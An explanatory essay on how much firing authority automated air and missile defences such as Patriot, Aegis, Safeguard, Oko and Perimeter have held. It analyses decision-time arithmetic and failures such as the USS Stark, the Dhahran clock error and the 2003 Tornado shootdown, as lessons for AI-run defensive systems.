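# Letting machines decide when to fire: what Aegis, Patriot, Oko and Perimeter teach about AI shields

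## What it means to let a machine decide to fire

Air and missile defence means finding an incoming attack and destroying it before it lands. Computers have done much of this work for half a century, because defenders may have only minutes or seconds to stop a missile, and a crew working by hand cannot always keep up. Safeguard, the first American system for shooting down long-range nuclear missiles to enter service, operated briefly in the 1970s, and its computers ran most of the battle once someone had given approval. The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system that entered service in January 1984, also has an automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017) recalls one of the manufacturer's engineers telling him that the company had adapted that mode's logic from Safeguard. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot and similar systems for the Army for more than 35 years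 and grew less optimistic about automation over that time.

Saying that a system like Patriot "decides" to fire is shorthand. It means that the system's program can launch a missile at a particular object without any person having chosen that object. People made only general choices beforehand, when they wrote the rules for telling one kind of object from another and switched on the mode that lets the system launch.

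### From detection to action

Every defence follows the same steps: detect, track, identify, decide, act and assess. Suppose something appears on the radar at an air base. Detection means only that the radar has picked up an echo, which might come from an aircraft, a flock of birds or another radar's interference. The computer then tracks the object by joining successive echoes into a path and working out its speed, height and position half a minute ahead. Identification is harder, because the defenders need to know both what the object is and whose it is. The path gives some evidence, since a ballistic missile comes down steeply and very fast. So does IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. A crew can add information that radar doesn't pick up, such as an airline timetable or a phone call from a neighbouring unit.

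The decision comes next, and it must follow the rules of engagement, the orders that state when a unit may fire. Acting means launching an interceptor and guiding it, and a Patriot operator can still abort the missile in flight. Assessing means finding out whether the shot hit, whether the threat is gone and whether it was a threat at all. Hawley doubts that the Patriot crew that destroyed an American fighter in 2003 knew for certain what they had hit.

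Errors early in the chain carry through to later links. If the computer builds a track out of interference, the identification step will label an object that doesn't exist, and the person or program deciding whether to fire will receive a labelled threat with a speed and a heading. So a person can formally hold the "decide" link and still depend almost entirely on what a machine did at the three links before it.

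### Who grants the authority

A machine can perform any of the six links, but people decide whether it may perform the fourth. Engagement authority is the right to order an attack on a particular target, and a person, a unit or a machine can hold it. Patriot can give this authority to an operator or to the machine, using the same radar, computer and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each engagement before the system fires, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

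American policy lets a machine do much of the work of an attack before treating it as the one that decides to fire. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that governs such weapons, classes a system as only "semi-autonomous" if an operator selects what it attacks, even if the system finds, tracks and identifies targets, draws the operator's attention to them, times the shot and homes in at the end. A system that can also select its targets is an autonomous weapon. The operator must select something fairly specific, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft rather than a type of aircraft. By that test, an officer who switches Patriot to automatic against ballistic missiles has chosen only a class of objects, and the machine selects the targets within it.

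The line between autonomous weapons and other weapons is blurry in places. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 analysis, gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm after a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the swarm hunts them one by one, it is unclear whether it is still attacking the group that the commander chose. The same analysis describes Anduril drones that can fly an entire mission unaided, though the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision. On this view, whether a weapon is autonomous depends on both what it can do and what people allow it to do.

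People can also take authority back from a machine without changing what it can do. After Patriot units had shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Air Force, which controls Army Patriot units in the field, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. But a short-range ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission, and in Hawley's judgment the order took Patriot out of the fight. He adds that, luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for it to stop.

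### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role in the decision. With a human *in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves the particular action. A banking app that holds a payment until the customer taps "approve" works this way, and so does Patriot in semi-automatic mode. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself unless a supervising person stops it. Adaptive cruise control keeps its distance from the car ahead without asking, but the driver can brake at any moment. Patriot's automatic mode works the same way. With a human *out of the loop*, the system acts and no person can intervene in time. A car's airbag, for example, inflates within a few hundredths of a second of a crash, too fast for the driver to stop it.

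Hardly anyone objects to an airbag firing without human approval, because its sensor measures something simple, few harmless events resemble a crash, and a needless inflation usually does limited damage. Each of these is much less true of air defence.

Whether a supervisor is "on the loop" or "out of the loop" depends on time as much as on design. A supervisor with a stop button is on the loop if he has a full minute to use it, but out of the loop if he has only two seconds, even if the manual says otherwise.

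One criticism of these terms is that whether the human is in the loop or out of it depends on where one draws the loop. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, gives the example of a pilot who launches an air-to-air missile that then guides itself to the target. Writers in War on the Rocks, a defence and security publication, would drop the terms altogether because they falsely imply that a person watches continuously. One weapon can also fit all three descriptions. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a legal commentator on a system that can run with a human in, on or out of the loop, as its operator prefers. These criticisms are fair, but they apply more to careless use of the terms than to the terms themselves. Most of the ambiguity goes away if the loop covers only the decision to attack a particular target and the label describes a setting rather than a machine.

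"Autonomous" is more confusing because sources define it differently. The Pentagon's directive calls a weapon autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human input, even if a supervisor can override it. Hawley uses "autonomy" only for systems in which people cannot intervene at all, and "near-autonomous" for operation under loose supervision. Patriot in automatic mode is therefore autonomous under the directive and near-autonomous in Hawley's terms. The official wording may change, since a 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

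### Stopping an attack and answering one

Unlike an interceptor, which stops an attack, a retaliation system saves nobody from an attack already under way. It is useful because it can deter an enemy from striking first, by convincing them that retaliation would ruin them.

The two kinds of system face different time limits. An interceptor is useful only until the incoming weapon arrives. A nuclear power that means to retaliate can launch on warning, while the enemy's missiles are still in the air, but its leaders then have only a few minutes to decide. Or it can wait for the explosions, which confirm that the attack was real but may also kill the people entitled to give the order.

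They differ even more in the consequences of a mistake. An interceptor fired by mistake can destroy an airliner with hundreds of people aboard, while a mistaken retaliation is a nuclear first strike, which the other side would probably answer.

American policy gives machines more latitude in defending against fast attacks than in using nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's directive normally requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. It waives that review for operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise, provided they target equipment and not people. For nuclear weapons, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's statement of nuclear policy, commits the country to keeping a human in the loop "in all cases" for the actions critical to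 a president's decision to use them. According to Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024), this is the only mention of a human in the loop in the Pentagon's strategy and policy.

### Four systems

Patriot combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers to protect an area on land against aircraft, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles. Crews first used its automatic mode in combat in 1991, against Iraqi Scud missiles. In 2003 Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18.

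Aegis is a US Navy combat system that ties a warship's radar, computers and missiles together. Its crews can choose how much of an engagement to automate. A person made the decision to fire in 1988, when the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, an airliner with 290 people aboard.

Oko was a network of Soviet satellites that watched for the heat of American missile launches. It could not fire anything, but its reports informed the decision whether to retaliate. In September 1983, it falsely reported an attack.

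The Soviet Union built Perimeter, nicknamed Dead Hand, because it feared that a first strike would kill its leaders before they could order a response. The system went on combat duty in 1985, according to a column in West Hawaii Today (2012) on Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on it. Its special rockets would fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order by radio, even if every other line of communication had failed.

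| System | What it senses | What it can do | Who decides | Time available | Can people undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Aircraft and missiles, by radar | Launch interceptors | The operator in semi-automatic mode; the system, under supervision, in automatic | Seconds to a few minutes | Only by aborting the missile before it hits |
| Aegis | Aircraft and missiles, by ship's radar | Launch the ship's missiles | The captain and crew, or the system under their supervision | Seconds to a few minutes | Not after the missile hits |
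| Oko | Heat of missile launches, from orbit | Raise a warning; it controls no weapons | Duty officers judge the warning; national leaders decide the response | Minutes | Yes, until leaders act on the warning |
| Perimeter | Nuclear explosions and loss of contact with the leadership | Broadcast launch orders to nuclear missiles | Sources disagree (see below) | No fixed deadline after the first explosions | Not after the missiles launch |

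The Perimeter row leaves out a dispute over how automatic the system is. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, used interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it to describe a system that was automatic except for a small team carrying out "certain mechanical procedures". *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a later book chapter on Russia's arsenal, agrees that the designers planned an automatic launch but concludes that the Soviet Union apparently never deployed that version, because of the danger that nobody would be able to stop it. In the chapter's account, people at a command centre have to give the order. According to its notes, almost no information about Russian command and control is available, so neither version deserves full confidence.

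The "minutes" in the Oko row can be very few. In 1995 the Russian warning system detected a rocket that turned out to be carrying scientific instruments, and President Yeltsin followed its flight on the terminal in his nuclear briefcase. The Russians realized it was not an attack after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before they would have had to decide whether to launch, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*. Russian officials later called the episode overblown.

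For the extreme cases in the last two columns of the table, most people would accept letting machines act where there are only seconds to decide and the damage is limited, and keeping people in charge where a mistake could end a civilization. That rule gives much less help with Patriot and Aegis, where there are only seconds to decide and the object on the screen may be full of people.

### The trade

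A defender who lets a machine decide to fire gains speed, and so can deal with many attackers at once, but the loss is harder to measure. Hawley calls the weakness brittleness. The machine's rules work on the cases their designers foresaw and handle odd or ambiguous ones badly. Operators have to make sense of those cases, "if they have the time and expertise to do so". That condition matters a good deal, and a person in charge can also get it wrong, as happened on the Vincennes.

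A defence can fail through a false alarm, when it treats something harmless as a threat, or through a missed threat, when a real attack gets through because nobody recognized it or acted in time. The Pentagon's directive allows for both, specifying in its definition of failure that minimizing the risk of hitting the wrong target does not mean "never engaging targets". What a defender gains and loses by giving up human judgment for speed therefore depends on how often each kind of error happens, how much harm it does, and whether a human operator would have done better.

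An AI shield would be an AI-run defensive system that detects dangerous activity and is authorized to stop it without a person approving each action. It might guard a computer network rather than an air base, and the activity it had to detect could look much more like ordinary activity than a falling missile does.

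## How much time a defender has, and what automation buys

A defender's time to decide depends on four quantities:

decision time = (detection range − last useful firing range) ÷ closing speed − reaction time

Detection range is how far away the attacker is when the defender first notices it. The last useful firing range is the shortest distance at which a shot can still stop it. Reaction time covers the steps between the order to fire and the launch, such as locking a radar onto the target.

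Suppose an aircraft is approaching a warship at 5 to 6 miles a minute, and the ship must engage it before it comes within 10 miles. (Miles here are nautical miles, about 1.85 kilometres each.) If the crew notices the aircraft at 50 miles, the aircraft will reach the 10-mile limit in between 6 minutes 40 seconds and 8 minutes. If the crew needs a minute to launch a missile, the captain has between 5 minutes 40 seconds and 7 minutes to decide. If the crew doesn't notice the aircraft until it is 30 miles away, he has only 2 to 3 minutes.

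Missiles leave much less time. A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves, so the curve of the Earth hides it from the ship's radar until it is perhaps 25 kilometres away. An Iraqi Scud, a short-range ballistic missile, flew at about 1.7 kilometres a second, based on the speed in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The ranges and reaction times below are round numbers for illustration.

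| Attacker | Detected at | Last useful shot at | Closing speed | Reaction time | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 50 miles | 10 miles | 5 to 6 miles a minute | 60 s | 5 min 40 s to 7 min |
| Sea-skimming missile | 25 km | 4 km | 0.3 km a second | 15 s | 55 s |
| Short-range ballistic missile | 100 km | 40 km | 1.7 km a second | 10 s | 25 s |

A better radar helps less against a faster attacker. Ten extra kilometres of detection range add about a minute against the aircraft, 33 seconds against the sea-skimmer and only 6 seconds against the Scud. A cut in reaction time adds the same number of seconds in every case, so it matters most against the fastest threats. Saving eight seconds by automating the launch procedure would give the crew facing the Scud about a third more time to decide, and the decision would still be theirs.

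### Too many targets for one crew

If n attackers arrive together and a crew spends t seconds on each, it can handle them all only if n × t is no more than the decision time. With 55 seconds available and 15 seconds per missile, a crew can handle three sea-skimmers, because four would take 60 seconds. Against Scuds, the same crew could handle one.

When missiles arrive in a stream, the crew's shortage of time may not show at first. If a new sea-skimmer appears every 10 seconds and the crew needs 15 seconds for each, every missile waits 5 seconds longer than the one before it. The crew finishes with the ninth 55 seconds after it appeared, and is too late for the tenth. Decoys take up the crew's attention in the same way, so an enemy can overload a crew without adding any real warheads.

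Despite his doubts about Patriot, Hawley thinks near-autonomous operation is clearly needed in this case. He warns that even operators who only supervise can be overwhelmed if they trust the machine too little and give it too little latitude. A supervisor who insists on reviewing every shot brings back the n × t problem.

### Why Safeguard ran almost by itself

Safeguard, which protected the silos of America's Minuteman nuclear missiles, had to cope with warheads that were both fast and numerous. A long-range warhead re-enters the atmosphere at roughly 7 kilometres a second and covers the last 100 kilometres in about 14 seconds. The designers of Sprint, the shorter-range of Safeguard's two interceptors, expected its whole flight to take no more than 15 seconds, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. The U.S. Army's *If at first you don't succeed…* describes a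 December 1970 test in which a Sprint reached its aim point, a fixed spot in the sky, about 10 seconds after launch.

No crew could have directed such a battle by hand. Brown, Fabisch and Rifenberg (1975) explain in *SAFEGUARD Data-Processing System* that the computers had to send the radar new commands at least every few milliseconds. They also identified and tracked the incoming objects, chose where to meet them, and launched and guided the interceptors. Bell Laboratories, which developed the system, concluded in its *History of ABM Development* that reaction times were so short that every operation had to be automatic, with people keeping only a veto.

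People kept the decisions they could make before the shooting started, along with a few ways to intervene. Both interceptors carried nuclear warheads, so neither could be fired until the president had released the warheads. After that, commanders under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado could tell the system to hold fire, stop engaging a particular target or force an intercept, according to *Ballistic Missile Defense Center*, a chapter on the command centre. The engineers also worked to speed up the release. Earlier Army nuclear weapons had relied on the responsible officers being close by. Safeguard used a coded remote link because release had to take less time than in any system the nuclear safety committee had reviewed, according to *Data Processing System*, a companion chapter.

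Hawley gives two reasons why this much automation suited Safeguard. The system was built for nuclear war, in which commanders would accept very high risks, and much of its battle would take place at the edge of space, where there is far less to confuse with a warhead than in the lower air where Patriot operates. The consequences of the two possible mistakes also favored automation. Holding fire against a real attack would mean losing missile silos, while firing at a false target would waste an interceptor and set off a nuclear explosion overhead, a serious accident in peacetime but a smaller matter during a nuclear attack.

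The system was weakest before anyone knew whether a war had begun. A 1969 objection published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) was that it needed a "hair trigger", to fire at exactly the right second after years of waiting and minutes of warning, but also a trigger stiff enough not to fire on a false alarm. The design partly answers this by leaving the decision to fire to the president and the exact timing to computers. But the president would have had only minutes to decide, and would have relied on warning sensors that could be wrong.

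Safeguard was never attacked, so nobody found out how well the arrangement would have worked. The U.S. Army's *Safeguard achieves full operational capability* dates the start of routine operation to 28 September 1975, and *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (2010) reports that Congress voted to close the system almost immediately. Automation removed the limit set by the crew's attention, but even if the system had worked perfectly, an enemy with enough warheads could have used up its 30 Spartan and 70 Sprint interceptors.

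### USS Stark: eight minutes without a defence

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet sea-skimming missiles at USS Stark, an American frigate patrolling the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp found in his official inquiry that the crew never fired a weapon or used a countermeasure (U.S. Navy, 2018).

The ship's radar picked up the fighter at about 21:01, eight minutes before the first missile hit. At 21:03, with the fighter 43 miles away, a sailor asked permission to radio a warning. The officer in charge of the ship's defence, who assumed that the fighter would fly past, told him to wait. At 21:05 the fighter turned towards the ship from 32.5 miles away, and nobody in the control room noticed. The officer saw the change of course on radar only at 21:07, the same minute the pilot fired his first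 missile. The first warning went out at 21:08.

The formula gives two deadlines here. The first was the moment the fighter could fire. The Exocet had a nominal range of 38 miles, and the fighter was closing at about 5 miles a minute, so at 21:03 the crew had one minute left. Shooting down the fighter in that minute would have been hard to justify, since Iraq was not at war with the United States, but the crew could have warned the pilot, called the captain, turned the ship and readied its defences without hurting anyone. The second deadline was the missile's arrival, about two minutes after launch.

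The Stark's defences were in a poor state. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can shoot down missiles by itself, was in standby. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* says the crew switched it to standby at about 21:08, while Sharp's inquiry says it was in standby throughout. It did not fire in either account. Its operator had gone to the toilet nearly twenty minutes before the attack. The air-search radar's automatic tracker was out of order. A sailor had to go out on deck to arm the launchers for chaff, a cloud of material that confuses a missile's radar. He took about 45 seconds and finished moments before the first missile hit. A lookout reported the incoming missile, but his report never reached the officer in charge.

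Letting Phalanx, the ship's automatic gun, fire without a person's permission would have helped only if the crew had also kept it working. *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported Sharp's judgement that the ship's combat system, "if properly employed", could have defended the ship before it was hit. But Phalanx had been failing one of its tests intermittently, the crew had not test-fired it since 22 March, and the ship never turned to give all its weapons a clear field of fire. The orders already allowed the captain to fire in self-defence before taking a hit, and the Navy changed its rules of engagement after the attack.

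### Dhahran: a clock that ran slow

On 25 February 1991, a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, wounding 97 people. The Patriot battery protecting the air base was switched on but never engaged the missile because of a fault in the machine itself.

After Patriot's radar spotted something that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted where the object would be next and looked only in that patch of sky, called the range gate. If the object turned up there, the system confirmed it as a Scud. The prediction depended on the object's speed and on the time, which the computer counted in whole tenths of a second and then converted into seconds. The conversion was slightly off because a tenth has no exact form in binary, much as a third has none in decimal, and the computer's registers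 could hold only 24 bits of it.

GAO gives the error after 100 hours as 0.3433 seconds. That is 3.6 million ticks of the clock, so each tick lost about 0.000000095 of a second. Multiplying the total error by the Scud's speed shows how far the gate had moved:

0.3433 s × 2,000 m a second ≈ 687 m

GAO's figure of 687 metres implies a speed of 2,000 metres a second, but elsewhere the same report gives 3,750 miles an hour (about 1,680 metres a second). At the lower speed the gate would have moved about 575 metres. The difference doesn't matter in practice, because Patriot lost track of a Scud once the gate had shifted by half its width. GAO puts that point at about 20 hours of running, when the shift was 137 metres, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

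On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Officials could have calculated the 20-hour limit from this, since a 50 percent shift takes two and a half times as long, but they did not because they assumed that crews never left the system on for so long. They corrected the software, and on 21 February told users that "very long run times" could cause trouble, without saying how long. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

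The Israelis found the error because they had attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had decided against them, fearing the recorders might cause unexpected shutdowns.

With a correct clock, the battery would have had a chance of intercepting the Scud, but it might still have missed. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that two principal documents did not support the Army project manager's claim that Patriot had succeeded against 70 percent of the Scuds. At Dhahran, though, the battery never fired, because without a confirmed track it had nothing to fire at in any mode.

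### Automation that gives people more time

Machines can also give more time to a person who keeps the decision to fire. They can detect an attacker earlier, prepare the weapon while the person thinks, or reduce the number of objects that need a decision.

Earlier notice might have helped the Stark. An alarm for any aircraft on a steady bearing and getting closer would have sounded at about 21:05, when the fighter turned, but the officer didn't notice the turn until 21:07. Those two minutes were as long as the missile's whole flight. The alarm would not have needed authority to fire. Chaff launchers that the crew could arm from inside the ship would have saved most of another minute.

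Sorting helps most when there are many objects. If 40 appear at once and each takes 15 seconds, a crew needs ten minutes. If a program sets aside 37 as harmless, the crew needs only 45 seconds, which is less than the 55 seconds it has against a sea-skimming missile. Safeguard did the same on a larger scale. Its long-range radar picked out threatening objects early, and its command centre combined warnings from other sensors.

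The drawback is that the program that sorts the objects also makes part of the decision. The range gate at Dhahran was meant to discard everything that wasn't a Scud, but it discarded an incoming Scud as well. The operators could not overrule it because the system never showed them a target. If a program sets aside 37 objects out of 40, the crew has no time to check those 37 during an attack. It has to check the program's sorting beforehand, with recorded data and tests, as the Israelis did.

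## Telling friend from threat: Patriot and the RAF Tornado

At Dhahran in 1991, Patriot's software discarded the track of a real missile. In the first days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it misidentified a British aircraft as a missile.

A Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at 2:48 a.m. on 23 March in Kuwait, when it was still 22 March in London, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun to descend and was a little under 18,000 feet up. An RAF board of inquiry examined the wreckage, the data recorder, and statements from British and American witnesses. Its findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

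The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions and so threaten the battery. The symbol for one appeared on their screen, heading straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no answer and fired. The inquiry found that they had obeyed the rules of engagement. It named eight contributory factors, including the software, the rules themselves, training, equipment and the routes laid down for returning aircraft.

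### How a descending aircraft matched a missile

To classify a track by its flight profile, the computer compares its speed, height, heading and rate of descent with stored limits for each kind of threat. It labels the object an anti-radiation missile if the values fall within the limits for that type and the object hasn't answered an IFF query.

The width of the limits matters, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the enemy has one type of anti-radiation missile, which arrives at 700 to 900 metres a second. A rule with those limits would ignore a jet descending at 250 metres a second. Now suppose the programmers widen the limits to 200 to 900 so that the rule also catches another country's slower missile, which arrives at 200 to 400 metres a second. The rule would then catch the jet too, whenever it descends towards the radar.

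As long as missiles and aircraft overlap in how they fly, narrowing the limits for what counts as a missile reduces false alarms but misses more threats, and widening them does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, the system needs additional evidence that distinguishes missiles from aircraft.

Patriot's programmers had based its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide, so the criteria were very broad. The Tornado met them as it began descending towards its base. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been "much tauter", based on the known threat from Iraq.

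Broad criteria make sense at first, because the Army may send a battery anywhere at short notice, intelligence about an enemy's arsenal can be wrong, and a missile that the rule leaves out may kill the crew. These reasons don't justify keeping the criteria broad once the Army knows which country it is fighting. The crew's training, like the software, was too general. It concentrated on generic threats and did not focus on Iraq's weapons or on recognizing false alarms.

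### Why nothing corrected the label

IFF should have supplied the further evidence. It has several modes that can work in parallel, including the unencrypted Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft in Iraq used, and the encrypted Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked throughout the engagement, and the inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply from the Tornado would have prevented the shootdown.

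The Tornado's ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. The RAF had procedures for flying home with a failed IFF, but the aircrew could use them only if they knew it had failed.

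A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that an object is hostile, because neither a missile nor a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder will reply. Patriot's criteria nevertheless counted the lack of a reply as one sign of a missile.

The battery could not fall back on Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, though a power failure that disabled the whole transponder would have disabled Mode 1 too.

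The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that a machine was choosing targets. It thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly, even without an IFF response. Such a picture can show where an object has been, and an object that other radars have tracked flying back from Iraq is unlikely to be a newly launched missile.

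Several safeguards therefore failed on the same flight, which would be very unlikely if the failures were unrelated. Suppose three checks each miss one friendly aircraft in 100. If their failures are independent, all three will miss the same aircraft once in a million flights. If a single fault always disables two of them together, all three will miss it once in 10,000 flights. The missing communications equipment may have had this effect. Without it, the crew lacked the wider picture, and the inquiry believed its absence might also have made the Mode 1 codes harder to get.

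The Tornado's route home added to the danger. The aircraft followed the published procedures for speed and height, but the inquiry thought it might have taken a different route if those procedures had allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the findings, asked that every aircraft test its IFF with a control authority after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit show a warning for any IFF failure.

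### What a delay would have gained

The crew had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if the crew had held its fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

So the label on the screen was provisional. An aircraft going home to land will eventually turn or level out, while a missile aimed at a radar keeps heading toward it. Each extra second of tracking helps to tell them apart. A crew that fires as soon as an object meets the criteria gives up the evidence it would have gained by waiting until the last useful moment.

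Waiting to fire may leave no time for a second shot if the first misses, and when many missiles arrive together, a delay on one leaves less time for the rest. Both risks are smaller when a crew faces a single track. But this crew believed that a missile was flying at them, and they could not know that the label would probably soon change. The inquiry gave no figure for how long they would have had to wait, so its view that the label would probably have changed is a judgement about the flight path, not a measurement.

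The finding supports waiting to fire more than it supports human control. A program can also hold fire until the last useful moment and drop the target if its classification changes. On the night of the shootdown, people decided to fire early because they had been trained to. A machine instructed to fire at the first match would also have fired early.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, studied Patriot's performance over the whole campaign and judged the system a substantial success as missile defence. Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

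Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). Patriot units shot down two of these aircraft, the Tornado and a US Navy Hornet that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. That is about one aircraft for every 20,500 sorties, which is a low rate. But Patriot engaged only eleven objects in all, nine missiles and the two aircraft, so 18 percent of its engagements were against friendly aircraft.

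Both figures are correct. They differ because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles:

share of engagements that are fratricides = (F × f) ÷ (F × f + T × h)

F is the number of friendly flights and f is the fraction of them that the defence attacks. T is the number of real threats and h is the fraction of them that it engages. In 2003, F was 41,000 and f was 1 in 20,500, so F × f was 2. T was 9 and h was 1, so T × h was 9. The table uses the same number of flights and missiles and changes only the error rate.

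| Friendly flights attacked | Expected number out of 41,000 | Real missiles engaged | Share of engagements that are fratricides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 (the 2003 rate) | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 9 | 4% |

A system that correctly spares 99.9 percent of friendly aircraft would therefore have attacked more than four friends for every enemy missile.

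This is why accuracy in a laboratory is such a poor guide to accuracy in a war. Suppose testers run a system with the 2003 error rate on 1,000 missile tracks and 1,000 aircraft tracks. There is a 95 percent chance that it will attack no friendly aircraft and the testers will record a perfect score. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one such mistake, they would need about 61,000 friendly flights, 50 percent more than the coalition flew in the whole campaign. A test with equal numbers of missiles and aircraft also fails to reproduce the proportion that matters, which in 2003 was more than 4,000 friendly sorties for each enemy missile.

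The base rate can change while the software stays the same. If Iraq had fired 900 ballistic missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, two lost aircraft would have been 0.2 percent of the engagements. That percentage measures how far an operator should trust the symbol on the screen, not the harm, since the same two crews would have been lost. In 2003 the symbol deserved much less trust than it would have in the heavy missile attacks that suited such an automatic system.

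The figures are rough, for three reasons:

- Two shootdowns are very few to estimate a rate from. If campaigns like this one produced two on average, about one in seven would produce none, and the system would look flawless.
- Sorties are an imperfect count of the chances for error. Many flights may never have come near a Patriot, while several batteries may have tracked others. With some 60 Patriot units in the field, the Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. If there were two million, the error rate was one in a million.
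- The calculation counts only engagements, and crews may have rejected other false labels without firing.

The 18 percent is also an average over two kinds of alarm. All nine real threats were ballistic missiles, but Patriot labelled the Tornado an "anti-radiation missile". The Defense Science Board's public summary mentions no Iraqi missile of that kind. If Iraq fired none at the Patriot units, every such alarm was false, however good the software was. This is a second reason to base the criteria on the known threat from Iraq, as the inquiry called for. A crew can learn more about an alarm from knowing which weapons the enemy has and uses than from a better radar.

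### The Defense Science Board's remedy

Two of the three shortfalls the Defense Science Board identified were Mode 4 IFF and poor sharing of information among Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and radar aircraft. Mode 4 "performed very poorly". Many training exercises had already shown this, and the panel was puzzled that the problem never attracted enough support for a lasting repair. People tended to assume that Patriot, Aegis and the radar aircraft exchanged tracks routinely, but the links and the means of matching one radar's tracks with another's did not exist, so a battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone".

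The last shortfall was that Patriot was largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software. This would suit a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The panel recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system's major actions, which it said would require new software, displays and training. It also recommended repairing Mode 4 and providing safe corridors for returning aircraft.

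More operator control alone would not have saved the Tornado. By the British account, the crew had a minute to decide and fired the missile themselves, but they had no reason to doubt the symbol. An approval step would not have given them one, though a link to other radars, a display showing how well the track fitted the criteria, or practice with false alarms might have. Operator control combined with these measures is a convincing remedy, but it is much less convincing if an army adopts only the rule that a person must approve each shot.

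Giving operators more control is also difficult because air defence leaves them little time to decide. The panel expected future wars to be more stressful than Iraq, with batteries defending against aircraft and missiles at once. In those conditions, identification is hardest and operators have the least time for each target.

### Three F-15s over Kuwait, 2026

Militaries have continued to shoot down their own aircraft. In December 2024 the crew of the US cruiser Gettysburg misidentified a Navy Super Hornet as a threat and shot it down as it prepared to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman. Both airmen ejected. Seck (2025) reported in *Five minutes of chaos* that a Navy investigation blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Tornado inquiry had also pointed to training and missing equipment.

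A larger loss followed on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, when three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake. All six crew members ejected safely. Iran was attacking at the time with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, the kind of mixed attack that the Defense Science Board had expected.

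"Air defences" can mean ground batteries or fighters, and early rumours pointed to a Patriot. Three days later New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) said the consensus was that a Kuwaiti Patriot was to blame. It mentioned a report that a fighter was responsible and acknowledged that the cause might be software, human error or both, but it still used the incident as a warning about AI in weapons.

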